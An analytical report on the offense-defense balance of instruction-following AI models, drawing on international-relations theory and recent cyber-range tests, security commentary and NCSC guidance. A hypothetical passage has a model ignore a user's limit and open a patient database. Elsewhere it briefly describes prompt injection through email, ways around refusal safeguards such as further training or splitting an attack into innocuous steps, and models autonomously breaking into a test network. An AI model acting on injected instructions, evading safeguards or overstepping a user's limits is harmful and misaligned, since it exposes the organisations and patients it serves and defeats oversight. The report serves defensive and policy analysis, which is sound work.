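# The offense-defense balance of general-purpose AI models that anyone can instruct

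## What the offense-defense balance measures

The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Scholars of international relations first used the idea to describe how hard it is for one state to defeat another's army and take its territory. Writers on computer security later borrowed it for attacks on software. In artificial intelligence, the question is whether attackers or defenders gain more when both can instruct the same capable model, and it is hard to answer.

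This report covers models that are both general-purpose and steerable. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as translating a letter, writing a program or planning an experiment. A steerable model follows the instructions of whoever is using it. The large language models behind chat assistants are the familiar example. A hospital's IT staff can ask such a model to look for weak points in the hospital's software, and a gang that wants to extort money from the hospital can make nearly the same request. It is therefore much less obvious which side a steerable model favors than it is for barbed wire, which mostly helps defenders.

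### Cost and timing

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the idea in a 1978 article, which *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) calls foundational. He argued that the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, gets worse as attack gets easier.

Jervis distinguished two meanings of "attack is easier." The first is that a dollar spent on attack does more than a dollar spent on defense. The second is that, with the forces both sides already have, a side does better by striking before its opponent does.

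Most later authors kept only the question of cost. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), the political scientists Glaser and Kaufmann argued for treating first-strike advantage as a separate concept, and Garfinkel and Dafoe follow them. Suppose two states park all their bombers in the open. Whichever state attacks first destroys the other's bombers on the ground, so striking first is a large advantage. Conquering either state may still cost far more than defending it, because bombers cannot occupy a city. A single measure would hide this difference, which matters because cost mostly affects whether rivals build up arms in peacetime, while first-strike advantage mostly affects whether a crisis turns into a war.

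In software, too, an attacker who knows of a secret flaw in a program has a reason to hurry, since the developer may find and repair it. This incentive is separate from how much the attacker had to spend to find the flaw and how much the developer would have had to spend to find it first.

### From a ratio to a function

With timing set aside, the obvious measure is a ratio of costs. Sean Lynn-Jones, in a 1995 article that Garfinkel and Dafoe quote, defined the balance as the ratio of offensive to defensive investment that the attacker needs to win. If a state must spend 3 million dollars on its military to beat a state that has spent 1 million on defense, the balance is 3:1.

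This definition assumes that the same ratio decides who wins at every level of spending. If 3 million is just enough against 1 million, then 6 million must be just enough against 2 million, and 300 million against 100 million. Real conflicts may not behave this way.

Glaser and Kaufmann avoid the problem, perhaps unintentionally. They divide the cost of the forces the attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed, so the ratio can change with the deployment. Garfinkel and Dafoe observe that this makes the balance a function of the defender's spending rather than a constant, a point the 1998 article does not highlight.

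Lynn-Jones's definition and the 1998 one also assume that an attack either succeeds or fails, and that the two sides' spending determines which. This may be adequate for the conquest of a province, but it poorly describes a cyberattack on a country's infrastructure. The attacker might black out one city and fail in four others, with no way of knowing beforehand which attack would succeed.

Critics of offense-defense theory had complained that the balance had no agreed definition and could not be measured. Glaser and Kaufmann replied in an article that the critics exaggerated the difficulty of measurement. The critics seem to have been right about the definition, though a little algebra can mostly fix that problem.

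The repair that Garfinkel and Dafoe propose is a contest success function, a tool that they take from the economics of competition and conflict and make somewhat more general. Let A be the attacker's investment, D the defender's investment, and S the attacker's success. Then

E[S] = F(A, D)

where E[S] is the success that the attacker can expect. Given any pair of investments, the function returns an expected result, which can be a probability or a quantity.

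Anyone using the function has to decide how to measure S and the investments. For an invasion, S could be the area captured, the economic value of that area, or a yes or no. Investments can be measured as resources, such as dollars, or as capabilities, for which military analysts have units like the Armored Division Equivalent, which adjusts the size of a ground force for its quality. They can also be measured as utility lost, meaning the value to the actor of what it gives up. Utility often matters most for strategy, but it is hard to measure. Dollars are easy to measure, though a dollar may not be worth the same to a ministry as to a gang.

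An invented example shows how such a function works. A gang wants to break into a hospital's computers, and all amounts are in millions of dollars. The gang first has to spend 1 million on tools and servers, which by themselves get it nowhere. Above that amount, its chance of breaking in is

F(A, D) = (A − 1) / (A − 1 + 2D)

and at or below that amount its chance is zero. Against a hospital that spends 1 million, a gang that spends 3 million has a chance of 2/(2 + 2), or one half.

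Garfinkel and Dafoe derive two metrics from the success function. The one that they call ratio-for-success starts from a result and works back to the spending. Choose a threshold of expected success, S*. Find the smallest investment with which the attacker reaches it. Then divide the defender's investment by that amount:

R(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

The gang needs to spend 3 million for an even chance against a hospital that spends 1 million, so the ratio-for-success is 1/3, or about 0.33. This ratio divides the defender's investment by the attacker's, so a higher number means an easier attack. Lynn-Jones and the 1998 article used the inverse, so Lynn-Jones's 3:1 becomes 1/3 here. Anyone comparing figures from different authors has to check which side's spending is the numerator.

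Success-from-a-ratio runs in the other direction. It holds the ratio of investments fixed and gives the attacker's expected success. If R* is the defender's investment divided by the attacker's, then the attacker spends D/R* and the metric is

F(D/R*, D)

If R* is set to 0.5, the gang spends twice as much as the hospital. When the hospital spends 1 million, the gang spends 2 million and its chance of success is 1/(1 + 2), or one third. If R* is set to 1, they spend the same amount, and the gang has no chance because its whole million goes on tools and servers. This metric generalizes an older measure of conquest, the probability that a determined aggressor could overcome a state with comparable resources.

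Both metrics depend on D, and the example shows how much that can matter:

| Hospital spends (millions) | Gang needs for an even chance (millions) | Ratio-for-success | Gang's chance if it spends the same as the hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 0% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.40 | 20% |
| 10 | 21 | 0.48 | 31% |

Lynn-Jones's 3:1 ratio is correct only in the top row. If the hospital raised its budget to 10 million, the gang would need 21 million, not the 30 million that a 3:1 ratio implies. Down the table, the gang needs less for each million the hospital spends, because its fixed cost of 1 million becomes a smaller share of its spending. In other conflicts, growth in spending on both sides can help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that a common pattern is OD-scaling, in which growth favors offense at first and defense later.

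The choice of threshold can matter even more than the level of spending. Against a hospital that spends 1 million, a gang that insists on a 90 percent chance of success needs 19 million, which gives a ratio-for-success of about 0.05. Against the same defenses, a gang that will settle for a 10 percent chance needs only about 1.2 million, which gives a ratio of about 0.82. A statement that offense or defense "has the advantage" is therefore incomplete without the level of spending and the chance of success the attacker requires.

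### One model, many balances

Garfinkel and Dafoe define an offense-defense balance relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors, and they suggest that it often makes more sense to speak of "an" offense-defense balance than of "the" balance. Historians who discuss how the balance moved over the centuries usually mean the balance for European states trying to capture territory.

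An offense-defense balance can be dyadic or systemic. A dyadic balance holds between two specific actors, such as England and France. A systemic balance describes a typical or idealized pair within a larger group, such as the states of nineteenth-century Europe. A new AI model can easily shift the two in different directions. It might leave one well-staffed bank safer against its most persistent attacker while leaving the typical small clinic more exposed to the typical criminal. The bank's dyadic balance would then have moved toward defense, and the systemic balance for clinics toward offense.

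The balance also depends on the attacker's objective. A cyberattacker may want to steal confidential information, interrupt a service, or damage machinery that computers control. Good backups let a defender recover quickly from an interruption but do not protect against theft. Each objective therefore needs its own success function, even if the attacker and the defender use the same model throughout.

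Some vocabulary from computer security is needed here:

- The attack surface is the full set of points at which someone could attack a target.
- A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use.
- An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability.
- A zero-day is a vulnerability that an attacker knows and the defender does not.
- A patch is a repair to software, and it protects only those who install it.

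Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, used four zero-days in Windows. Governments and criminal organizations are believed to stockpile zero-days.

The concept of an attack surface applies to more than software. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model, a surface is a set of points, and each side can cover each point to varying degrees. In an invasion, the points are places along the front, and a side's coverage of a point is the force it has concentrated there. In a contest over zero-days, the points are the vulnerabilities in a system, and a side covers one by finding it. Each point has its own success function, and a further rule combines the local results into the overall success of the attack. Because both kinds of conflict share this structure, one theory can treat armies and software together.

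The concept of an offense-defense balance leaves open who counts as the defender, which is a problem when it is applied to software. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone with an interest in patching a system as a single defender, and they measure the attacker's success by the number of zero-days it acquires. By this measure, an attacker gains nothing from a flaw once anyone on the defending side has found it, but a clinic that never installs the patch can still be attacked through that flaw. Counting zero-days and counting computers broken into can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same year, and a claim about "the cyber balance" may rest on either count.

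The same model can also help someone write a fraudulent email or understand a pathogen. Garfinkel and Dafoe list phishing (messages that trick people into, for example, giving up their passwords) and attacks with pathogens among the cases they leave for future work. Their results about zero-days do not carry over to those cases without a new argument, partly because vaccines take longer to develop than software patches.

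### Three ways in which technology moves a balance

New technology can change a balance through three pathways, according to Garfinkel and Dafoe.

It can introduce a new form of conflict. There was no cyber balance to discuss until people could attack one another's computers.

A new technology can change the success function of an existing form of conflict, so that the same investments lead to a different result. Two armies of a given size would have fought a different war with the weapons of 1850 than with those of 1914, and the conventional view is that the earlier weapons favored the attacker more. Scholars often argue that the European powers failed to foresee the attrition of the First World War because they hadn't noticed how machine guns and barbed wire had changed this function.

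Technology can also leave the function unchanged and increase the investments that go into it, by making actors richer or their tools cheaper and more powerful. Theorists have paid less attention to this pathway, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think this neglect was understandable when theorists mostly studied ground invasion. Technology does not increase the number of soldiers as directly as it increases the number of software flaws an actor can find.

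A steerable model can work through all three, but the case is strongest for increased investment. Running another copy of a piece of software often costs little, and the cost tends to fall with the price of computing. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat automated discovery of vulnerabilities mainly as increased investment, since a better tool amounts to more searching effort for whoever runs it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also conjectured in 2019 that automation might change the success function, because highly optimized tools may tend to find the same flaws. They called for data on how much the tools' discoveries overlap. Suppose a program has ten vulnerabilities, and the attacker and the defender find five each. If they search independently, the attacker can expect to hold two or three that the defender missed. If they find the same five, the attacker has no zero-days. Two sides that give similar instructions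 to the same model might well overlap more than two human teams would, which would help the defender.

AI models can create new forms of conflict. If a company uses a model to read and act on its email, an outsider can hide instructions in a message, and the model may obey them. A company without such a model isn't exposed to this attack.

The distinction between a changed function and increased investment depends on the unit of measurement. In the example of the gang and the hospital, each has a budget of 1 million dollars. If a new model lets every dollar buy ten times as much capability, an analyst who measures investment in capability will conclude that both sides have moved along the same function, from 1 to 10. An analyst who measures it in dollars will conclude that the function has changed while the budgets have stayed the same, since the gang's tools and servers now cost 100,000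 dollars instead of a million. Both analysts calculate that the gang's chance has risen from zero to 31 percent.

That figure depends on the gang and the hospital getting the same tenfold benefit. The gang's chance is 82 percent if only the gang uses the model, and stays at zero if only the hospital does.

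## Which assumptions about states fail when anyone can instruct the model

Political scientists took up the offense-defense balance because they thought it could help explain why states fight. Their explanations assume that states know who their rivals are, can inspect one another's forces, and can retaliate, and that each state has a government that decides how to defend the whole country. Little of this holds for a criminal who instructs an AI model from a rented server, so the theory's predictions need checking one assumption at a time.

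### The security dilemma and the classic prediction

The theory starts from the security dilemma. A state that fears its neighbor buys weapons. The neighbor can't be sure that the weapons are only for protection, so it buys weapons too, and both states end up poorer and no safer. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack is easier than defense and on whether defensive forces look different from offensive ones. These two variables give four possible worlds. In the most dangerous one, attack is easier and nobody can tell the two kinds of force apart.

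*Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) lists ten ways easy conquest makes war more likely. The best known involve fear, pre-emption and arms races.

Fear can lead even a contented state to attack. If its border is hard to defend, the state has a reason to seize a mountain pass beyond that border, and its neighbors have a reason to resist fiercely.

Pre-emption is more useful when attackers need less of an advantage to conquer, because small changes in force then matter more. Suppose a surprise strike turns a 2:1 disadvantage into a 2:1 advantage. If conquest takes a 3:1 advantage, neither state can conquer the other before or after the strike. If it takes only 1.5:1, the state that strikes first can conquer a rival that could have conquered it before the strike.

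States keep large forces ready because the first weeks of a war may decide its outcome, and this speeds up arms races. They also hide more from one another, so each arms against the worst case it can imagine.

Van Evera added that a false belief that conquest is easy is enough to produce all this, and in his case studies the perceived balance mattered more than the real one.

Van Evera reports the political scientist James Fearon's objection that states should be more careful about going to war when conquest is easy, because they risk losing everything. Van Evera thought the logic was sound but found very few policymakers who had reasoned that way. His evidence comes from case studies of Europe since 1789, ancient China, and the United States since 1789. *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* (Valeriano 2017) cites a 2005 article by other researchers as an empirical rejection of the entire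 theory. The classic prediction that easy conquest makes war more likely is plausible, but political scientists haven't settled it.

### Why easier attack can leave states better off

In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe accept that easier attack makes war more likely, but deny that it always leaves states worse off. In their model, two identical states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. They define a state's welfare as what it can expect to have over time, after paying for arms and war.

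When defense has a large advantage, a small army is enough to deter attack, so states spend little on keeping the peace. As attack gets easier, each state has to spend more on deterrence and welfare falls, until deterrence fails and the states fight. After that, welfare rises again as the offensive advantage grows, so the curve of welfare against offensive advantage is U-shaped. States are still best off when defense is strongest.

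The rise has two causes. If attackers nearly always win, being the attacker matters more than having a slightly larger army, so states spend less on arms. Wars also end sooner, with fewer stalemates. Bressler and colleagues give the example of Japan, where warlords fought for over a century while land was hard to take and hold. Around 1600, better organization and new technology let three successive leaders conquer their rivals, and a long peace followed. Bressler and colleagues still urge caution, because leaders have often expected a quick war and got years of attrition, as Germany did when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

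Very easy attack is beneficial largely because the winner of a conquest absorbs the loser and never has to arm against it again. A gang that breaks into a hospital's computers doesn't then protect the hospital from other gangs, so the hospital has to keep paying for security. The right-hand side of the U therefore has no obvious counterpart when anyone can instruct the model. Part of the reasoning may still apply, since if intruders nearly always got in, a hospital might sensibly spend less on keeping them out and more on backups.

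### Two parties who know each other

Bressler and colleagues' model contains only two states. Van Evera's theory allows for allies and neutral powers, but it still requires each state to know whom it fears.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a very different attacker, a criminal who wants money, has technical skill, and is short mainly of human labor. AI agents, which are models that carry out many steps on their own, supply that labor. The criminal has no interest in any particular victim and tries to make as much profit as possible from a large and varied population. Attacker and victim may have no prior relationship.

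Pre-emption then makes little sense, since the hospital doesn't know whom to strike. The spiral of mutual fear doesn't apply either. In one version of the game that Bressler and colleagues analyze, attackers have the advantage but both states prefer peace, and each attacks only because it expects the other to. If each could convince the other that it would not attack, they could avoid war. A gang that attacks for profit isn't acting out of fear, so reassurance wouldn't stop it, and the hospital's software repairs don't prompt it to arm itself.

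Opportunism is most of what remains of Van Evera's list. When attacks cost less and succeed more often, more people are tempted to attack. The two sides may still outspend each other year after year, but not because of the security dilemma.

States that use models against each other still face the security dilemma, and software adds a risk that stockpiling tanks doesn't. In the policy brief *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology studies at Cornell University, pointed out that when a government keeps a vulnerability secret for later use, it also leaves its own country's infrastructure open to attack through that vulnerability.

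### Weapons that reveal intent

A state that builds fortresses gives its neighbor some evidence of its plans, because fortresses can't be used to invade. Even among states, this signal works only under narrow conditions. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argued that when defense has the advantage, even states with bad intentions have a reason to buy defensive weapons. Buying them is then weak evidence of good intentions. In his account, a state can safely reveal its motives only if offensive and defensive forces differ and neither has the advantage.

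A general-purpose steerable model fails the first condition. Access to it reveals almost nothing about the user's intentions, because a bakery and a gang can hold the same subscription. The instruction may not reveal much more. Suppose a company asks a model to find a flaw in its payroll program and write an input that triggers it. The company needs that input to confirm the flaw is real and test the repair. An attacker with a copy of the program can send exactly the same request. The two users differ in whose computers they will send the input to, and they need not mention that in the request.

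Even before AI, attackers and defenders in computer security used some of the same techniques. Security professionals routinely hire people to break into their own systems, which is called penetration testing. Slayton observes that a state may also enter a rival's network only to gather warning of attacks. This looks the same to the rival as preparation for an attack, because only the intent differs.

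Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders need AI agents that can attack. For years, they say, skilled labor was so scarce that attackers either concentrated on a few valuable targets or used crude automated tools against thousands. Defenders could assume that nobody would design an attack for a small, obscure system. That assumption fails once agents can tailor attacks with little skilled labor. Defenders can't learn which vulnerabilities an attacker would use, or how, from tools that only look for vulnerabilities, but they can find out by having an agent attack a copy of the system first.

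They also argue that developers can't solve the problem by making models harmless:

- Removing examples of attacks from the training data leaves the model able to reason about code and invent new attacks.
- Anyone who can train the model further can weaken its habit of refusing harmful requests.
- A filter that examines one request at a time can miss an attack that someone has split into innocent-looking steps.
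- Restrictions on access stop working once a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, become public.

If this is right, a rule that keeps offensive ability out of models mostly disarms the defenders who obey it.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that offense and defense need the same abilities, so they try to distinguish the two outside the model. They would keep strong offensive agents inside cyber ranges, which are isolated replicas of real systems, and log everything the agents do there. Developers would use the results to train separate agents that only detect, explain and repair flaws, and would release only those. An inspector could then judge intent from where an agent runs and which tools it may use.

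Zhuo and colleagues' proposal is sensible, but it has the same weakness they find in other safeguards. If someone leaked or copied an offensive agent's weights, the cyber range would no longer contain it. A defensive agent's explanation of a flaw also helps anyone who wants to exploit it. Zhuo and colleagues concede that keeping expert hacking ability in responsible hands would be very hard.

They also consider the objection that criminals may avoid agents because attacks require stealth and reliability. They answer that earlier criminal tools, such as kits for producing phishing messages, were unreliable at first and still made money. This is an argument from precedent and doesn't measure how many criminals use agents.

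A company that runs a model on its own servers can still partly distinguish offensive from defensive use, because it can see a customer's whole series of requests and could demand proof that the customer owns the system under test. No state can inspect a rival's plans so closely. But the company can't see what an attacker does with a private copy of the model.

### Retaliation that an attacker has reason to fear

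Retaliation can keep the peace even where attack is easy, because it makes winning expensive. Bressler and colleagues derive an exact condition. Let G be the value of the issues in dispute, which the two states split evenly in peacetime. Let L be the value of ruling the other state's territory, a the spending on arms, c the cost of the war to the winner, and δ the weight that a state gives to the future, between 0 and 1. All values are shares of one state's resources per period. A state prefers peace even to a certain victory when

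c > G/2 + δ(L + a)

The right-hand side is the winner's total gain from the other half of the disputed issues and, from the next period on, the loser's territory and the savings on arms. With invented values of G = 0.2, L = 0.5, a = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, it equals 0.73. If the winner would lose more than that to retaliation, neither state attacks, however easy attack is. Bressler and colleagues suggest that nuclear weapons could have this effect when each side's weapons can survive a first strike.

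A victim who can't identify the attacker can't raise c. The attacker also has far less to lose from failure. In the model, a state that loses a war ceases to exist, whereas a thief whose attempt fails can try another target. If each attempt costs $5 and a success brings in $10,000, the thief profits as long as more than one attempt in 2,000 succeeds.

Van Evera thought that threats by peaceful states could deter more than they provoke, but only under rare conditions. The aggressor has to know that its own conduct caused the hostility, believe that the other state has no aggressive aims, and be unable to destroy the forces that threaten it. These conditions are largely irrelevant when the attacker is anonymous, because the threat doesn't reach them.

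This assumption fails only partly. Analysts traced Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, police sometimes catch criminals, and a company can close the account of a customer who misuses its model. Valeriano puts some hope in agreements and taboos against harming civilians. These may restrain governments that care about their reputation, but they give an anonymous thief little reason to stop.

### A defender who decides for the whole territory

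One person with the authority to move forces along a whole front can strengthen or ruin a state's defense. Between 1939 and 1941, as Van Evera recounts, Stalin moved most of the Red Army out of strong positions and forward into newly seized land, which made the Soviet Union much easier to invade. In the First World War, defending commanders used railroads to rush troops to whatever point the enemy attacked.

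No one has authority over all of a country's software. One company may have written the program that holds a clinic's records, another may have installed it, and the clinic may be responsible for updating it. Valeriano notes that many intruders get in through outside vendors or simple human error. Zhuo and colleagues expect attackers to enter through badly maintained devices and websites and then move on to more sensitive systems. A clinic that secures its own systems can therefore still be breached through a careless contractor.

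A steerable model can give every one of these organizations good advice at low cost, but it doesn't give any of them the power to make the others follow that advice. Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumption of a single defender is a reasonable simplification for counting zero-days, but it poorly describes a defense that requires several organizations to act.

### Slayton's case for judging one pair at a time

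Given how many of these assumptions fail, an analyst might give up on a general cyber balance altogether. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, came close to that position before large language models were in wide use. She proposed to compare what each side gains from an operation, after subtracting what it spends:

(benefit of offense − cost of offense) relative to (benefit of defense − cost of defense)

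The costs depend on how skillfully each organization manages complex technology and how complicated its goal is. The benefits depend on how much each side values the goal. These factors vary between pairs of opponents, so an offense-defense balance applies to a particular pair with particular goals, not to "cyberspace" as a whole.

Slayton accepts that complexity gives attackers an edge in principle. If flaws are scattered at random through a huge program, the defender is unlikely to find every one before the attacker finds one. But defenders have full access to their own systems and can scan them continually, and software makers can check for common errors before release. She blames most defensive failures on bad management and attributes most offensive successes to simple goals, such as breaking into a network. Damaging the machinery that the network controls is much harder.

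Slayton's main evidence is Stuxnet. To sabotage the centrifuges at Natanz, the attackers had to know how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure inside them, and people generally don't store such knowledge on computers. Gathering this intelligence was the main expense. According to the estimates Slayton summarizes in her *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders only tens of millions, while both sides appeared to value Iran's nuclear program at about 10 billion dollars a year. Stuxnet delayed the program by less than three months, according to her policy brief.

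The attackers did badly on cost alone, spending perhaps ten times as much as Iran, but the comparison changes when we include the value of their goal. If the program was worth 10 billion dollars a year, a three-month delay would be worth 2.5 billion and a one-month delay about 800 million. This arithmetic is crude, because a delay isn't the same as a loss and Slayton's figures are only orders of magnitude. But it suggests that an operation can be worth the money to the attacker even if it costs far more than the defense. Slayton also warns that a determined adversary may be willing to pay.

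Valeriano objected that Stuxnet is probably an outlier, because Natanz was an isolated and hardened target. He also thought public records of breaches and military wargames could supply better data. Slayton replied that an influential case deserves study even if it isn't typical. She added that many breaches stay secret and that successful intruders rarely report their false starts, which are part of the cost. An organizer of a National Security Agency exercise told her that his team didn't count intrusion attempts, because keeping records would distract the people making the attempts. Valeriano seems right that we can learn little from Stuxnet about ordinary theft from a clinic, but Stuxnet is still a good counterexample to the claim that all cyber operations favor the attacker.

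A model that supplies skill could weaken this argument. Slayton found that skilled labor made up most of the costs on both sides of Stuxnet. If thousands of strangers can now get much of that skill from a model, attackers will differ less in skill. A single new model could then shift the balance for many pairs of attackers and defenders at once, and it would again make sense to talk about a technology's effect on the balance.

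Skill is only part of her account, though. Suppose two clinics use the same model and receive the same list of flaws, but only one employs someone to act on it. The model has made their skill more equal, so most of the remaining difference comes from organization. Complicated goals also remain hard to achieve if the attacker needs knowledge that nobody has written down. Her argument therefore looks weaker for simple goals, such as stealing files, but still fairly strong for sabotage.

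Researchers disagree about which side gains more from the new supply of skill. *Deception and Detection* (Maschmeyer, 2026) argues that defenders do, because offense needs creative deception, which models handle poorly, while defense needs pattern recognition, which they do well. This argument rests partly on the limits of current models, so better ones could overturn it. Zhuo and colleagues cite recent work that expects attackers to gain more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) leaves the overall verdict open and examines only how AI might shift the current balance. That question is easier to answer because it doesn't require agreement on who was ahead to begin with.

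### From pairs of states to society as a whole

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, move in the opposite direction from Slayton. They argue that the release of an advanced model affects everyone, so the analysis should treat society as the party that the model harms or protects. They identify six factors, each with two parts, and use disinformation as their worked example:

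| Factor | Its two parts | Example from disinformation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw capability potential | Breadth and depth of ability | Medical knowledge helps people write false health advice and also helps them detect it |
| Accessibility and control | Level of access; complexity of interaction | Free access lets more people produce false stories |
| Adaptability | Ease of modification; transfer of knowledge to other models | Users can train away a safeguard or adapt a detector to a new trick |
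| Proliferation, diffusion and release methods | Control over distribution; reach and integration | A developer can't easily track a model after publishing its weights |
| Safeguards and mitigations | Technical safeguards; monitoring and auditing | A provider can notice an unusual volume of requests |
| Sociotechnical context | Geopolitical stability; regulatory strength | Weak enforcement lets propagandists work with little risk |

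The framework suits a model that anyone can instruct better than a theory of two states does, because it doesn't require a named attacker and it includes people who never chose to take part in any conflict. It also helps a developer decide how to release a model, because the developer can change access, distribution and safeguards. Corsi and colleagues single out access as a possible bottleneck, since tight control limits what anyone, including defenders, can do with even a very capable model.

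The six factors are less precise than the investments in Garfinkel and Dafoe's success function. They have no units, and no rule combines them into an expected result. Several of them help both sides, so an analyst can't infer from a model's broad abilities which way the balance will move. Corsi and colleagues claim that offensive uses are often easier to develop, but they base this on general reasoning and examples such as deepfakes, not on a calculation from the factors. They propose measurable indicators and computer simulations as future work.

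Even with better measurements, analysts would have to decide how to add up gains and losses across society. Suppose a new model halves the number of successful attacks on a country's banks, from four a year to two, and triples the number on its clinics, from 20 to 60. If an attack costs a bank 50 million dollars and a clinic 1 million, total losses fall from 220 million dollars to 160 million, while the number of victims rises from 24 to 62. Analysts will therefore conclude that the model has helped defense if they count money, but offense if they count victims.

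## What instruction-following gives attackers and defenders

A new AI model usually has more knowledge than its predecessor, refuses different requests, and reaches different customers. Any of these changes can shift the offense-defense balance, so an analyst has to hold them fixed to measure the effect of steerability.

### Steerability apart from knowledge and refusal

Suppose a developer makes two versions of a model with the same knowledge of computers, the same refusals, and the same customers. They differ only in how closely they follow the instructions they accept. A hospital technician tells each version to look for flaws in the web server and leave the patient database alone. The version that follows instructions more closely does exactly that, while the other sometimes stops halfway, examines the wrong server, or opens the database.

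Steerability therefore consists of pursuing the user's goal and keeping to the user's limits, and a model can be good at one but bad at the other.

Analysts should count refusals separately from other failures to do what the user asked. If a model obeyed every hospital and refused every gang, an analyst who counted refusals as poor steerability would give it a mediocre score and miss how strongly it favored defenders.

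Corsi and colleagues also separate a model's raw capability from its safeguards and from access to it, but steerability isn't one of their six factors. The closest factor is interaction complexity, which includes how finely a user can control the model's inputs. They expect simple interaction to limit misuse, and richer interaction to allow more sophisticated applications and more unintended ones.

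Real tests can hold only some of this fixed. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models, it often switches off their cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. This largely removes refusals from the comparison. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes one such test, on a simulated company network named Zero Energy. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. All three had the same task, so the difference probably reflects their capability more than how readily they followed the instruction.

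### From a goal to a corrected result

A user turns a goal into an instruction. The model acts on it, and then a person or the model itself checks the result and corrects what went wrong. Every step used to require human skill. A model can supply much of that skill, but at some steps it saves attackers and defenders different amounts of work.

Attackers used to have to plan the steps of an attack before they could write the instruction for it, but they no longer have to with models like those in the Zero Energy test. The models started with access to the network but no login for the target domain. Their objective was to recover the scrambled form of one administrator's password, and AISI told them nothing about how to do it.

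A defender's goal is harder to state in one line than an attacker's. "Keep intruders out" omits everything the hospital needs to keep running. Someone has to know, for example, that an old scanner stops working if its insecure connection is closed. A model can supply general knowledge of networks, but not this local knowledge unless someone has written it down. Attackers therefore save more work at this step.

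Carrying out the action takes technical skill, and here the savings look closest to equal for attackers and defenders. In the Zero Energy test, the models used knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals, and they built or repaired their own tools. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. These costs come from favorable conditions, since AISI had no staff watching for intruders and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended.

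Defenders can buy the same skill to search their own systems. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, a British official said the government was finding vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that criminals have adopted ARTEX and similar sets of agents, which developers built for legitimate penetration testing. A guest commentary from the defense institute RUSI argues that if both sides have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will move to work where people still add something, such as recruiting an insider.

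Checking the result used to require judgment, but the attackers' agent on Zero Energy either had the administrator's password hash or didn't. The security company Irregular builds its tests the same way. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, each model receives "a verifiable security objective", with no flaw planted for it to find. A hospital that sees no intruders can conclude much less, because its defenses may have worked, nobody may have attacked, or an intruder may be inside unnoticed.

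To correct a failure, someone has to diagnose it and try again. An attacker whose exploit fails usually loses some time and computing. A defender repairing a copy of a program loses no more than that, but a failed change to a running system may interrupt someone's work before the defender can try again. The defender also has to get other people to act on what the model found. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked whether anyone would resolve the findings of a national vulnerability scanner or whether they would simply disappear.

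### Chismon's argument that attackers can use agents more freely

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), turned the difference in checking and correction into a general argument. His post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts from a maxim he credits to the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers face only technical problems and defenders only political ones.

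An attacker's questions are mostly technical, such as whether an exploit exists for a given vulnerability. Martin (2026) argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that automated tools handle attackers' work well because success is easy to detect. An exploit works or it doesn't, and malicious software either contacts its operator or stays silent, so an agent can keep trying until it succeeds. Defensive work often has no clear state of success, so an agent may have no signal that it should stop or that it has made things worse.

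Defensive actions can also disrupt the systems they are meant to protect. A patch can cut off remote access for staff, and a firewall rule can block a program the business needs. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each such action and answer for it. He wrote that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's computers and a botched defensive action that does the same.

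Chismon advised starting with low-risk uses. The NCSC gives five criteria for judging the risk of automating a defensive action: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table applies the ordinary meaning of each criterion to two hypothetical jobs in a hospital.

| Criterion | What the hospital would ask | Summarizing threat reports for an analyst | Adding a firewall rule |
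| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach | How much does the action touch? | One analyst's reading | Every computer behind the firewall |
| Impact | How bad could a mistake be? | A misleading paragraph | Doctors can't open test results |
| Criticality | How important is the affected system? | Other sources can replace the summary | Patient care depends on it |
| Predictability | Can staff tell beforehand what will happen? | Mostly | Only if they know every connection in use |
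| Reversibility | Can staff undo it? | They delete the summary | They remove the rule, but can't undo delays in treatment |

The safest jobs tend to be those in which the agent only advises a person, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. This saves less work, because the person still has to read the advice and act on it. Chismon wanted research into how to prove that an action is low-risk before an agent takes it. For example, an agent might analyze traffic logs to show that the organization knows every route its clients use to connect. If that worked, the firewall rule in the table would become much more predictable, and the hospital could hand over more of the job.

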